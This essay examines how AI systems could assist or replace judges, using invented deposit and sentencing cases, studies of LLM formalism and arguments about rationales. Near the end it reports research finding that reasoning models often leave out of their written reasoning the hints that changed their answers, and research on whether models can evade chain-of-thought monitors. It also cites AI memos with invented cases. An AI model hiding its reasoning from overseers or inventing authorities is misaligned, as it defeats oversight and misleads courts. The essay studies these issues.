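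A judge also chooses and trains her own clerk, whereas the court's administration usually buys the AI tool and a company trains it. The judge can question an LLM as often as she likes, but its answers are also generated text and may not describe how it produced the draft. A clerk also has a reputation to protect. She would probably soon lose her job if she handed in a memo in which ten of the eleven cases were invented, like the AI memo in the survey of federal judges.

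The clerks of Japan's Supreme Court may be a closer human counterpart to a tool that serves a whole court. They are experienced mid-career judges assigned to the court as a whole, and they often deliberate among themselves before presenting their views. Dane cites a study by David Law that found them more influential and independent than American clerks. A court-wide LLM lacks their experience and does not deliberate as they do, but its suggestions, like theirs, reach every judge.

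The machine sometimes assists the clerk rather than the judge. Wu reports that two federal judges issued rulings in 2025 that contained AI errors, such as made-up cases and quotations, and blamed the errors on a clerk and an intern. Choosing a good clerk does little to prevent such errors if the judge doesn't know what work the clerk has delegated to AI.

Senior British judges keep a stricter rule. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on the study of twelve British judges mentioned in the previous section. Five sat in the UK Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in a county court. In three hour-long focus groups, one online and two in London, the researchers asked the judges how they work now, where they thought people or AI would do better, and how their jobs might change. One researcher then coded the transcripts for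 themes. This method can show what judges worry about but not how common a view is, and one county court judge is a very small sample of the courts that handle most everyday disputes. The judges also spoke in front of colleagues, which may have made some of them more cautious.

One participant said that a judicial assistant might research the law or prepare a chronology, but the judge would then read the cases and documents and write every word of the judgment. Most of the judges at that level agreed. Judges who work this way can use a machine's chronology much as they use an assistant's, because they treat both as guides to the file. Some participants pointed out that an assistant's job exists partly to give a young lawyer an opportunity. A court that replaces its assistants with software may therefore save money now but have fewer well-trained candidates for the bench in twenty years.

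### The expert

A judge relies on an expert because the expert knows something the judge doesn't. In the carpet case, a flooring specialist might testify that this kind of carpet lasts ten years. The judge cannot check this from her own knowledge, so the procedure has to provide other ways to test it. In an English or American trial, the tenant's lawyer can ask the specialist how many such carpets he has examined and who is paying him, and can call another specialist who disagrees.

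A risk-assessment tool fits this model fairly well because it addresses a question of fact that a law degree does little to help answer. If the developer discloses the formula, the tool is in one respect easier to examine than a person, since a defence lawyer can change one entry, such as the number of earlier arrests, and see exactly how that affects the score.

Judges may not find that exercise useful, however. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes a study in which eight judges thought aloud while making practice decisions about release before trial. They saw scores from a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment, along with explanations of how the score would change if a fact about the defendant were different. At first the judges took the imagined facts for real ones. Once they understood the explanations, all eight essentially ignored them. Nobody's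 liberty was at stake, and the study tested only one way of displaying the explanations, so a better design might work. But the study shows that explanations can address the kind of question a cross-examiner would ask without influencing the judge.

LLMs are harder to examine. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which reveals how a system reached its output, from one that is merely plausible. An LLM asked why it proposed $450 may reply that the carpet was halfway through its life, but that may have played no part in producing the figure. Human experts also give tidy reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways. But experts testify under oath, and a lawyer can compare their evidence with their notes, their earlier reports and what they said in other trials. Testimony from the tool's developer would help only partly,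 because the developer could explain how the tool was built and tested but would know nothing about the carpet.

The expert comparison misleads most about where the advice is given, because an expert witness normally speaks in front of both parties. A judge who privately asks a chatbot how long carpets last has obtained expert evidence that neither side can hear or answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that European human rights law already requires courts to disclose the relevant documents they hold, but no case has yet settled what this means for judicial AI. The comparison also covers only part of the judge's work. English and American courts do not normally hear expert witnesses on their own domestic law, because the judge is supposed to know it or find it out. An LLM that proposes a reading of "fair wear and tear" is therefore giving advice that courts do not ordinarily accept from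 an expert.

### The colleague

Judges on a panel are equals. They can argue with one another, but they can override a colleague's vote only by outvoting it. The UK Supreme Court typically sits in panels of five and the Court of Appeal often in panels of three. A judge in the British study said this is because a court is "more likely to be right with five judges over one".

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this claim in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If each member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent (one member's mistake makes another's no more likely), a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty.

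If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1% of cases, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, or about 83.7% with five such judges. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each of the three judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

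Suppose two of the three judges follow the same AI tool, which is also right 70% of the time. Their votes always form the majority, so the panel is right exactly as often as the tool. The third judge may have read every page of the file, but her vote never changes the result. All three still sign the judgment, so it looks to outsiders as if three people had weighed the case.

Partial reliance does less damage. If the two judges each follow the tool in a random half of their cases and form their own view in the rest, both follow it in only a quarter of cases, and the majority is right 76.3% of the time. Dyevre (2026) finds in *Man and Machine* that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions, so complete deference is an extreme case.

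If a better tool is right 80% of the time, a three-judge panel on which two judges follow it is also right 80% of the time, slightly more often than three independent judges. But if only one judge follows it and the other two work without it, the majority is right 82.6% of the time. So even a court with an accurate tool can gain by having some judges form a view before they see the output.

Judges on real panels do not make fully independent errors, because they attend similar law schools and hear the same lawyers. Participating US Supreme Court justices have also shared advice since 1972 through a pool that divides the first review of incoming petitions among their clerks. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which some hard cases may lack. It leaves out discussion, which makes judges less independent but can also make each of them better informed.

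The judges in the British study valued discussion highly. One described how they meet before and after a hearing to explain their views, and said "we can't have a room of robots doing that". Another presumed that a plurality of opinions would be pointless in an AI world. Solovey and colleagues took this to mean that an algorithm would probably have a single line of reasoning. That is too strong, since an LLM can give different answers to the same question and a court could consult several models. But five answers from one model come from the same training, and even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. Their errors are therefore likely to overlap, so they would be a poor substitute for five judges.

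An LLM can still raise objections, which is one useful part of a colleague's job. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge, told Wu that before a hearing he might ask AI to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. When a respected colleague disagrees after hearing the same evidence, the disagreement is itself a reason to think again. But a model told to find weaknesses will usually find some even in a good argument, so the judge learns something only from the content of the objection.

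### The supervisor

Trial judges in most countries already work under a kind of supervision, because an appeal court can reverse their rulings. The appeal court usually does this after the judgment, at a party's request, and gives public reasons. Chinese courts have added software that checks a ruling before the judge issues it.

The software grew out of an older problem of how to supervise judges. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that court presidents and division chiefs used to sign off on the decisions of front-line judges. Reforms after 2014 ended that power and made judges responsible for life for the quality of their cases. But court leaders still had to supervise sensitive cases, including disputes that might affect social stability and rulings that might conflict with earlier ones. Many became unwilling to do so because they feared it would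 be seen as unlawful interference. Courts then built platforms to make supervision more systematic. For instance, the high court of Jiangxi province had found that its staff identified sensitive cases largely ad hoc and told its leaders about some too late.

Tools that compare a ruling with similar cases serve the same purpose. The Diplomat (2019) reported that many local courts were developing systems to show judges similar rulings, and that some had tried to build an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differed significantly from them.

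Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, describes how such tools now work. Before ruling, the judge must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. If her draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system issues an alert, and some platforms also propose a correction. She must justify the departure to the court's leaders before she can proceed.

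Suppose the tenant's judge worked under such a system, and in 190 of 200 earlier carpet cases the landlord kept between $300 and $600. After reading the agent's message about the mark in the bedroom, she awards the landlord nothing. The alert correctly identifies her ruling as unusual, but it cannot show whether the ruling is wrong. If she awards $450 instead, she does not have to explain it to anyone. A judge who is unsure, or hoping for promotion, has a good reason to choose an amount in the usual range.

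Luo concludes from fieldwork and documents that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning and that judges start from a recommended outcome, then look for precedents to support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province said that a platform for drafting judgments offered "multiple-choice justice". Luo's short account does not give the number of judges who took part or how often they overrode an alert. Papagianneas relies mainly on official court reports and does not examine how judges use the platforms. The two accounts are therefore stronger evidence of what the systems are for than of how much they change rulings. Papagianneas also cites research in which court leaders avoided recording their interventions even though the rules required them to, so a formal duty to keep records may be a weak safeguard.

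Consistency is still a legitimate aim. Two tenants with the same stain should not get different results because they were assigned different judges, and one of the British judges listed consistency among the advantages of AI. But it is difficult to decide which cases are the same. Du and Yu point out in China Justice Observer that selecting a similar case takes discretion, which the system is in many ways meant to restrict. According to Luo, internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. When they do, discretion moves from the judge to people the parties never meet.

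Whether the alert acts as a colleague or a supervisor depends largely on who receives it. If only the judge sees it and she can dismiss it without a record, it works more like a colleague who mentions a case she may have overlooked. If it goes to someone who influences her career, it becomes a way to control her. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* that the growing interest in algorithmic governance and attacks on judicial authority around the world could be connected. Courts outside China should also be careful with reassuring labels. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" have very different meanings in Chinese and common-law courts.

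### Matching the roles to the levels of delegation

The British judges suggested tasks for AI at every level of delegation. The table matches some of these tasks with the human role that fits each best. The last two columns are an assessment based on the comparisons above, not the judges' proposals.

| Level | Tasks that some of the judges would hand over | Closest human role | Where the comparison misleads |
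|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical tasks | Proofreading, bulk administration | Court office staff | One wrong setting can affect every file |
| Finding information | Legal research, once it is reliable | Law clerk | An LLM may invent a case where a clerk would report finding none |
| Summarising and analysing | Setting out the facts in an appeal | Law clerk, or a colleague when it raises objections | The tool may give every judge on the panel the same blind spot |
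| Recommending or drafting | Suggested sentences, first drafts in busy courts | Expert for a risk score, law clerk for a draft | The parties may never see the advice, and the draft may come before the judge has any reasons |
| Deciding | Some small claims, extensions of time | None of the four | A clerk or an expert leaves the decision to a judge, and a colleague is a judge |

The judges differed on where to draw the line between human and AI work. One was certain that AI could save 10% of the working day by summarising the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. Others were firm that humans should find the facts in a first trial, because this may depend on who is telling the truth. Another contrasted a cheap AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car with decisions to send someone to prison or take children into care, where this judge struggled to see a role for AI. This judge was sorting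 tasks by what is at stake, which the levels of delegation don't measure.

One judge imagined testing the effect of AI by giving it to a random half of judges and seeing whether fewer of their decisions were appealed. Others doubted that this was practical, and one suggested that collecting enough data would take far too long. Appeals would also be an imperfect measure, since a tenant who can't afford to challenge a wrong ruling may accept it.

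The table has no row for the supervisor because its levels measure how much work the software does, while supervision depends on how much power people give its output. A deviation alert may require only a search and a comparison, which would place it near the middle of the scale. But a judge who must explain every alert to her court president may have less freedom than one who receives a complete draft and can discard it.

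## The case for letting machines decide

People who defend letting a machine decide alone compare it with the judge it would replace, rather than with a clerk or an expert. They argue that it would cost less, treat like cases alike and get the law right more often. Each claim needs its own evidence, which is much better for some than for others.

### D'Amato's computer and Volokh's test

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the American law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) imagined a computer judge loaded with the constitution, statutes and past decisions of one jurisdiction. Researchers would code the facts of thousands of earlier cases and who won each one. When a lawyer typed in new facts, the program would use regression to calculate whether they lay closer to the plaintiffs' victories or the defendants', and output a number such as 0.476 or −0.77. The plaintiff would win if the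 number was positive, and a number near zero would mean that the precedents were divided. A jury or some other human body would still find the facts.

D'Amato made two assumptions that he called bold and did not try to prove. The first is that existing law contains an answer to even the hardest case, though Hart's penumbra gives us reason to doubt this. The second is that the computer has no discretion, because the same facts always produce the same result. He asked what a society would lose if both were true, and whether "human judgment" is only a polite name for arbitrariness or bias.

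Eugene Volokh's version does not require the law to have a single right answer. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues from roughly these premises:

1. What matters about a judge is the quality of the decisions and opinions, however the judge arrives at them.
2. The fair comparison is with the average judge whom the machine would replace.
3. A machine could write opinions that persuade expert readers at least as often as that judge's opinions do.
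4. So a court should in principle accept the machine as a judge, provided that it is secure against hacking and similar attacks.

The first premise is the most contentious, since many critics think that a correct outcome is only part of what a court owes the parties. The second is easier to accept. Nobody can hire a perfect judge, and a tenant whose case goes to an overworked judge gains nothing from better judges elsewhere. Volokh adds that the standard should be higher for more senior courts, so an AI candidate for a supreme court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

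Volokh proposes testing the third premise with a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average performers complete the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, assesses the results without knowing which are the program's. To decide a case, the program would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome, then choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Volokh would start such a program as a staff attorney and promote it to judge if its drafts consistently persuaded judges to adopt them.

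Volokh uses persuasion as the test because experts disagree about which rulings are correct, but every reader can say whether an opinion convinced them. He trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to lawyers. That experience would not help them much if they read only the opinions. In the carpet case, a judgment that left out the agent's message apologising for the mark in the bedroom could be very convincing to anyone who hadn't seen that message. The panel would need the whole file, which would make the contest slower and more expensive.

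Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test. He proposes showing the same recorded testimony, in which some witnesses lie and others are mistaken, to the program and to several judges, then comparing their findings. A program that had passed only the persuasion test would therefore be qualified to apply the law to the stain, but not to decide when the stain appeared.

### Access and cost

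D'Amato developed his argument about cost in a dispute over psychotherapy. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written DOCTOR, a program that imitated a therapist largely by reflecting patients' statements back to them, and he was appalled when psychiatrists took it seriously as a treatment. D'Amato replied that most people could not afford a therapist, so for them the alternative to the computer was no therapy. Similarly, a tenant who gives up $900 because she can't take two days off work to sue for it may be better off with a machine that is right most of the time than with no ruling.

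But D'Amato also saw that courts differ from therapists. The parties don't pay the judge, and small-claims courts already keep their fees low or waive them for poor litigants. Lawyers and delay are the larger expense, and a mechanical judge reduces that expense only if it shortens the dispute. His computer would let each lawyer enter the facts her client hoped to prove, and then the facts the other side might prove. If her client won on both sets, the opponent would have no reason to continue. An LLM could provide such advance answers only if both sides could use it and its answers to them were consistent.

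The published figures come from people selling the technology. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, say that their product Arbitrus cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000 and performs as well as human arbitrators, who decide disputes privately when the parties agree to use them instead of a court. Even if the claim is accurate, $10,000 is more than eleven times what the tenant is suing for. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, cites Re and Solow-Niederman's warning that firms marketing AI adjudication will have an incentive to emphasize the biases of human judges.

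There is still a good general reason to expect savings, because once a court has a working program, each further decision costs very little. Volokh expects businesses to have paid for most of the development already, because they will want software that writes their legal briefs. Cheap decisions would help the poor, but they could also let a landlord with 4,000 flats sue tenants over every stain.

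### Consistency between judges

Human judges disagree with one another, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. Crootof cites Eren and Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

A larger study, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, one of 21 magistrates chose between release on a personal bond and a secured bond, which normally requires a cash payment. When the researchers matched similar cases, a single magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people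 aged 24 or younger, so the outcome for a young defendant could depend heavily on which magistrate heard the case.

The team also tried to describe each magistrate with a small decision tree, a few yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases. After the team set aside decisions that no good tree could predict, each tree matched 75% to 100% of its magistrate's rulings. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a rule that refused everyone a personal bond would have matched 82.5% of all the decisions in the data.

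The researchers set aside between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions. When they read the records for a sample of these, every one involved an error in the data, charges outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A tool working from the same database would miss all of this. It would give the same answer for two people whose records look alike, even if one of them had just explained to the magistrate why her record was wrong. Manchanda and colleagues do not propose replacing the magistrates, partly because people need someone to turn to when an algorithm or its data is wrong.

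An invented example shows how much consistency could be worth. Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 36 months. The judges of one court are unbiased, so their sentences average 36 months, but their errors have a standard deviation of 12 months. A tool gives every such burglar 42 months. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the right answer, which equals the square of the average error plus the variance:

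MSE = bias² + variance

For the judges this is 0² + 12² = 144, and for the tool it is 6² + 0² = 36. By this measure the tool is much better, and would remain so until its bias reached 12 months. The next table applies the same figures to 1,000 burglars, assuming the judges' errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

| | Judges | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 6 months too long |
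| Mean squared error | 144 | 36 |
| Burglars who get at least two years too much | About 23 | 0 |
| Burglars who get more than 42 months | About 309 | 0 |
| Total excess over the right sentences | About 0 | 6,000 months, or 500 years |

The tool spares 23 people a very bad mistake, which is a serious point in its favour. But about 691 of the 1,000 would have received a shorter sentence from a judge. The judges' errors fall in both directions and roughly cancel out across the court, while the tool's error makes every sentence too long. Squaring the errors hides this because it counts six months too many and six months too few as equally bad, although many people would say imprisoning someone for too long is worse.

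A uniform error is in one way better than a varying one, because the court can remove it completely by taking six months off every sentence, while no single adjustment would correct the judges' errors. But somebody has to notice the error first, and in a real court nobody can look up the right sentence. Disagreement among judges makes errors easier to notice, because a defence lawyer can point to the burglar who got 30 months. If every burglar gets 42 months, the lawyer has no shorter sentence to point to, and 42 starts to look correct.

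The tool's error might also fall on only some defendants. If its sentences are exactly right for half of the burglars and 12 months too long for the other half, its mean squared error is 72, still half the judges' figure. Those given the extra year could all come from the same neighbourhood. A court could also reduce the spread without a tool by averaging four judges' independent proposals. The average would have a mean squared error of 144 ÷ 4 = 36, the same as the tool's, and no bias. But every burglary would need four judges, so the tool would still be cheaper.

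A court that buys an LLM has to choose which one, and different models can give different answers to the same question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a better opportunity arises and damages can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party rather than ruling on a dispute, so courts using them might not differ as much. Still, if neighbouring courts bought different models, the outcome of a case could depend on where it arose, even if each court were consistent in its own decisions.

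### Accuracy and the formalist machine

In the burglary example, the right sentence was stipulated. Researchers who compare real judges with LLMs have to find a substitute for it, and their choice affects what their results mean.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. All the LLMs it tested deviated less from that average than the judges did. The paper therefore suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. But the result is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. If the judges were all six months too harsh, a model that matched their average would be too harsh as well and still get a perfect score.

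Another possible standard is the judgement of expert readers, which one blinded study used in a test similar to Volokh's contest. According to Lawfare, contract law professors preferred AI answers to common hypothetical problems over other professors' answers in roughly 75% of comparisons. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's answers. This supports Volokh's third premise more directly than any evidence available when he wrote. However, a hypothetical problem has settled facts, and the professors were answering questions rather than deciding between two people in a courtroom.

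In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) used the stated law as their standard. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, without success. They called it a formalist, meaning one who decides by the stated rule or precedent and gives no weight to sympathy or consequences that the rule leaves out.

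Spamann and Klöhn (2016) report the original experiment with the judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The two defendants' affirmance rates differed by 45 percent, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. This weakens the claim that human judges at least explain themselves. It is also a problem for Volokh's argument, because a panel that read only those opinions would not have learned what influenced the decisions.

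But the experiment was small, with about eight judges in each of its four versions. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law, and a model that followed it closely may have given it too much. A larger experiment, however, suggests that the judges' response was not due to chance. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

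In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a second comparison, on choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute that touches several states. The human results came from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), which asked 61 federal judges to decide a fictitious car accident case. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, the accident and the parties' shared home were in Kansas or Nebraska, and either the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Some judges had to apply the older rule, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply the modern standard, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

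The judges had 50 minutes, and the law seemed to influence their decisions only weakly. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add in a summary that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older rule. Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported in an earlier abstract that many judges also awarded full compensation where the law appeared to cap damages. Sympathy had no effect this time, so the first experiment does not show that judges generally favour whoever they feel sorry for.

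According to Posner in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. D'Amato had used almost the same problem, choice of law after an accident, to illustrate how his computer would work. The accuracy argument now has experimental support for this kind of question, where the facts are fixed and the law is in the file.

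### Whether stricter judging is better judging

Law students also took part in the war crimes experiment, and they decided the case much as GPT-4o did. Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 91 students from elite American law schools with the 31 judges and found that the students followed the law and were not swayed by sympathy. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. It's a good question, but it doesn't settle the matter, because experience may teach judges when a rule should give way or only that they can get away with bending it.

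The best argument for applying rules strictly is that other people rely on them. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic tenant takes money from a landlord who followed the law. D'Amato points out that a legislature changes the law for future cases, while a court that "reforms" it harms a party who could not have known the law would change. Judges also feel more sympathy for some litigants than for others, perhaps for those with a deferential manner.

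Kieffaber (2026) argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as written, have no consistent reason to object to a machine that does this better than people. He imagines a new country whose "Judge.AI" also tells citizens in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber has a financial interest because he helped to build Arbitrus, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. The argument does depend on the text having an answer, and in Fuller's example of the army truck on a pedestal, the text has an answer that hardly anybody would want.

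Strict rule-following can also stop the law from improving. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox* (1965), a passenger from Wisconsin sued over a car accident in Nebraska, where a statute would probably have barred her claim. A long line of Wisconsin precedents applied the law of the place of injury. The state's supreme court overruled them, because everyone involved, including the insurer, was from Wisconsin. A program that fitted the facts to earlier cases would have applied Nebraska's law. D'Amato suggests that the ruling may have been unfair to an insurer that had set its premiums by the old rule. He accepts that his computer would keep precedents fixed, and he leaves it to legislatures and the highest court to change them.

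Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish codified justice, which relies on standard procedures, from equitable justice, which values discretion and mercy. Suppose a landlord sends his list of deductions a day late because he was in hospital on day 30, the deadline. Under codified justice, he must return the whole deposit, as would a landlord who simply forgot. Under equitable justice, a judge might excuse him if the tenant lost nothing by the delay. Most legal systems are meant to provide some of each, and judges are expected to tell the two landlords apart.

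LLMs seem to find it hard to balance rules and justice. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules. In the deposit case, a model given the first instruction would probably punish the landlord in hospital, and one given the second might excuse the landlord who forgot. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance the two better. If they don't, whoever writes the instruction decides in advance how to balance rules and mercy in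 every case.

Re and Solow-Niederman plausibly warn that automation could shift a society's values towards codified justice. A court can count the files it closes and how often like cases end alike, but it has no similar count of the times a judge was right to make an exception. After some years of automated rulings, lawyers may stop asking for exceptions, and the absence of requests will look like evidence that nobody needs them. Crootof points out that the common law already tends to conserve rules, and that turning a rule into an algorithm gives it a new kind of permanence. D'Amato relies on legislatures to correct the machine, but a legislature is unlikely to amend a deposit statute for one landlord in hospital.

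### Where the argument is strongest

The three grounds are strongest in different kinds of case. Cost matters most in small claims, where people give up because suing isn't worth the trouble. Inconsistency does the most harm in bail and sentencing, where it can keep someone in custody for months longer. The best evidence of accuracy concerns legal questions with agreed facts and a clear rule. The case for letting a machine decide is strong only where at least two of these grounds apply and a mistake is easy to reverse.

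Small claims in general do not qualify, despite the low stakes. D'Amato observed that they typically depend on disputed facts rather than difficult law, and the experiments with LLMs did not test whether the models could judge who was telling the truth. He thought criminal cases the worst place to begin, partly because an American jury can acquit someone who is guilty under the law and a computer cannot. A hidden six-month error would do the most damage in sentencing, even though the consistency figures make automation attractive there.

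D'Amato himself chose the questions that courts settle before they reach the merits, such as jurisdiction, procedure and choice of law. Parties with weak cases spend heavily on these to wear down the other side, and he thought most people would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to a perfect one. He also suggested that a higher court could review every result between −0.05 and 0.05, where the precedents are almost evenly balanced. An LLM gives no such number unless someone builds a reliable measure of doubt, so a court would otherwise need another way to find the close cases. Some procedural rulings end a claim for good, so they matter as much as a judgment on the merits.

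Commercial arbitration between companies is another good candidate. The parties can agree beforehand to let a machine decide, both can afford advice about the risk, and a wrong answer usually costs only money. Posner's lecture raised the possibility that AI would spread in private adjudication before it did in courts, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform. The case is weaker when one side is a consumer who accepted arbitration in the small print.

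In *AI Jurisprudence*, Datzov (2024) proposes sorting judicial work into AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated tiers by type of case. Among deposit claims, the best candidate for the automated tier is one in which the landlord admits missing the 30-day deadline. Even then, a landlord who was in hospital would need a way to reach a human judge.

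## Arguments that judicial reasoning should not be delegated

The case for automation is mostly about results, since a machine might rule more cheaply, consistently or accurately than the judge it replaces. This section covers five arguments that something would still be wrong even if it did. Some apply only to a machine that decides alone, while others also apply to recommendations and drafts.

The deposit claim is too simple to test all of these arguments. In another invented case, a bookkeeper has stolen $40,000 from his employer and pleads guilty. The sentencing guidelines recommend 20 months in prison and list the facts that can change this, such as earlier convictions, repayment and young children at home. The judge may suspend any sentence of up to two years, which would let him stay at home as long as he commits no new offence, but she has no rule for when to do so. Between the bookkeeper's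 arrest and the hearing, his only son died in a climbing accident. He asks for mercy because he can't face prison this year. He doesn't claim that the death excuses the thefts or makes him less likely to steal again.

### The right result on the wrong grounds

A rationale is the set of considerations that justify a decision, and a cause is whatever produced it. If the tenant asks why she lost her $900, "because the stain wasn't there when you moved in" is a rationale even if it is mistaken, while "because the judge had missed lunch" is only a cause, even if it is true.

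Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), builds on this difference with two imaginary judges. The Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a perfect physicist who predicts the ink marks of a ruling from the position of every particle. The syntax monster predicts the same words from patterns in existing texts. Both always produce exactly what a human judge would have written. Suppose one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer would describe particles or word patterns, which wouldn't tell Tom why he *ought* to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast doesn't need to explain why anyone ought to do something.

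His argument has three premises:

1. A legal decision should have the right rationale as well as the right result.
2. A rationale must at least attempt to justify the result, as an appeal to a rule or precedent does.
3. An AI system reaches its results through statistical correlations, which do not attempt to justify anything.
4. So an AI system's legal decisions are deficient, however accurate they are.

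This argument sets a low standard for people. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's whim does. The argument also covers only systems that work from correlations in data. It doesn't seem to apply to a rule-based program that returns a deposit because 30 days have passed, since that program applies a rule that people wrote.

Volokh would reject this demand for a rationale. He deliberately asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a bystander could also supply supporting reasons afterwards, and nobody would call them the basis of the ruling. He adds that in many cases no answer is right before the court decides. The outcome then counts as right partly because the court reached it by a defensible process, and weighing reasons is easier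 to defend than following correlations. This argument is persuasive for the bookkeeper's sentence but less so for a missed deadline, where the right answer exists before anyone goes to court.

A harder problem is that human judges may leave what moved them out of their written reasons. In the war crimes experiment described in the previous section, sympathy for the defendant strongly affected the judges' decisions, and none of them mentioned it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this kind of doubt would discredit human courts without making machines any better. That reply is fair, but his standard guarantees only that some reason moved the judge, not that the parties will ever read it. Sympathy is a consideration in the defendant's favour, so the judges in the experiment meet the standard even though they wrote down other reasons.

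Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have trouble hiding what they are doing when they can't complete a task without writing out the steps. A sentencing recommendation is probably closer to the multiple-choice questions, because a model can settle on a number of months before it writes any reasons. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may report their reasoning more or less faithfully.

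The written reasons of judges and models don't reliably show what led to their decisions, so the argument depends on whether a system that works through correlations can decide for a reason. In the same war crimes case, GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent but hardly changed with sympathy. If a decision is based on whatever would have changed it, the model's decisions were based on the precedent more than the judges' were. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that the model was only predicting which outcome people would regard as correct.

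Developers train such a model to predict, but that doesn't settle what the trained network does when it reads a precedent. Brains also run on processes that do not themselves justify anything. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that human justification happens at the level of conscious reasoning, which does not reduce to neural activity, whereas an algorithm does reduce to the activity of its circuits. Many philosophers would dispute this contrast. He also says that his argument does not assume machines are unconscious, so it is unclear why reasoning could emerge from neurons but never from correlations.

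He holds that better models would not help, because they would only predict more accurately. His example is software that flags hate speech. The software matches human moderators better when it learns from their past judgments about whether a post broke the rule than from their judgments about whether it contained hate speech, but in both cases it predicts what a moderator would say. He is right that accuracy alone wouldn't answer his objection, but evidence about a model's internal workings might, if it showed that the model was applying a rule.

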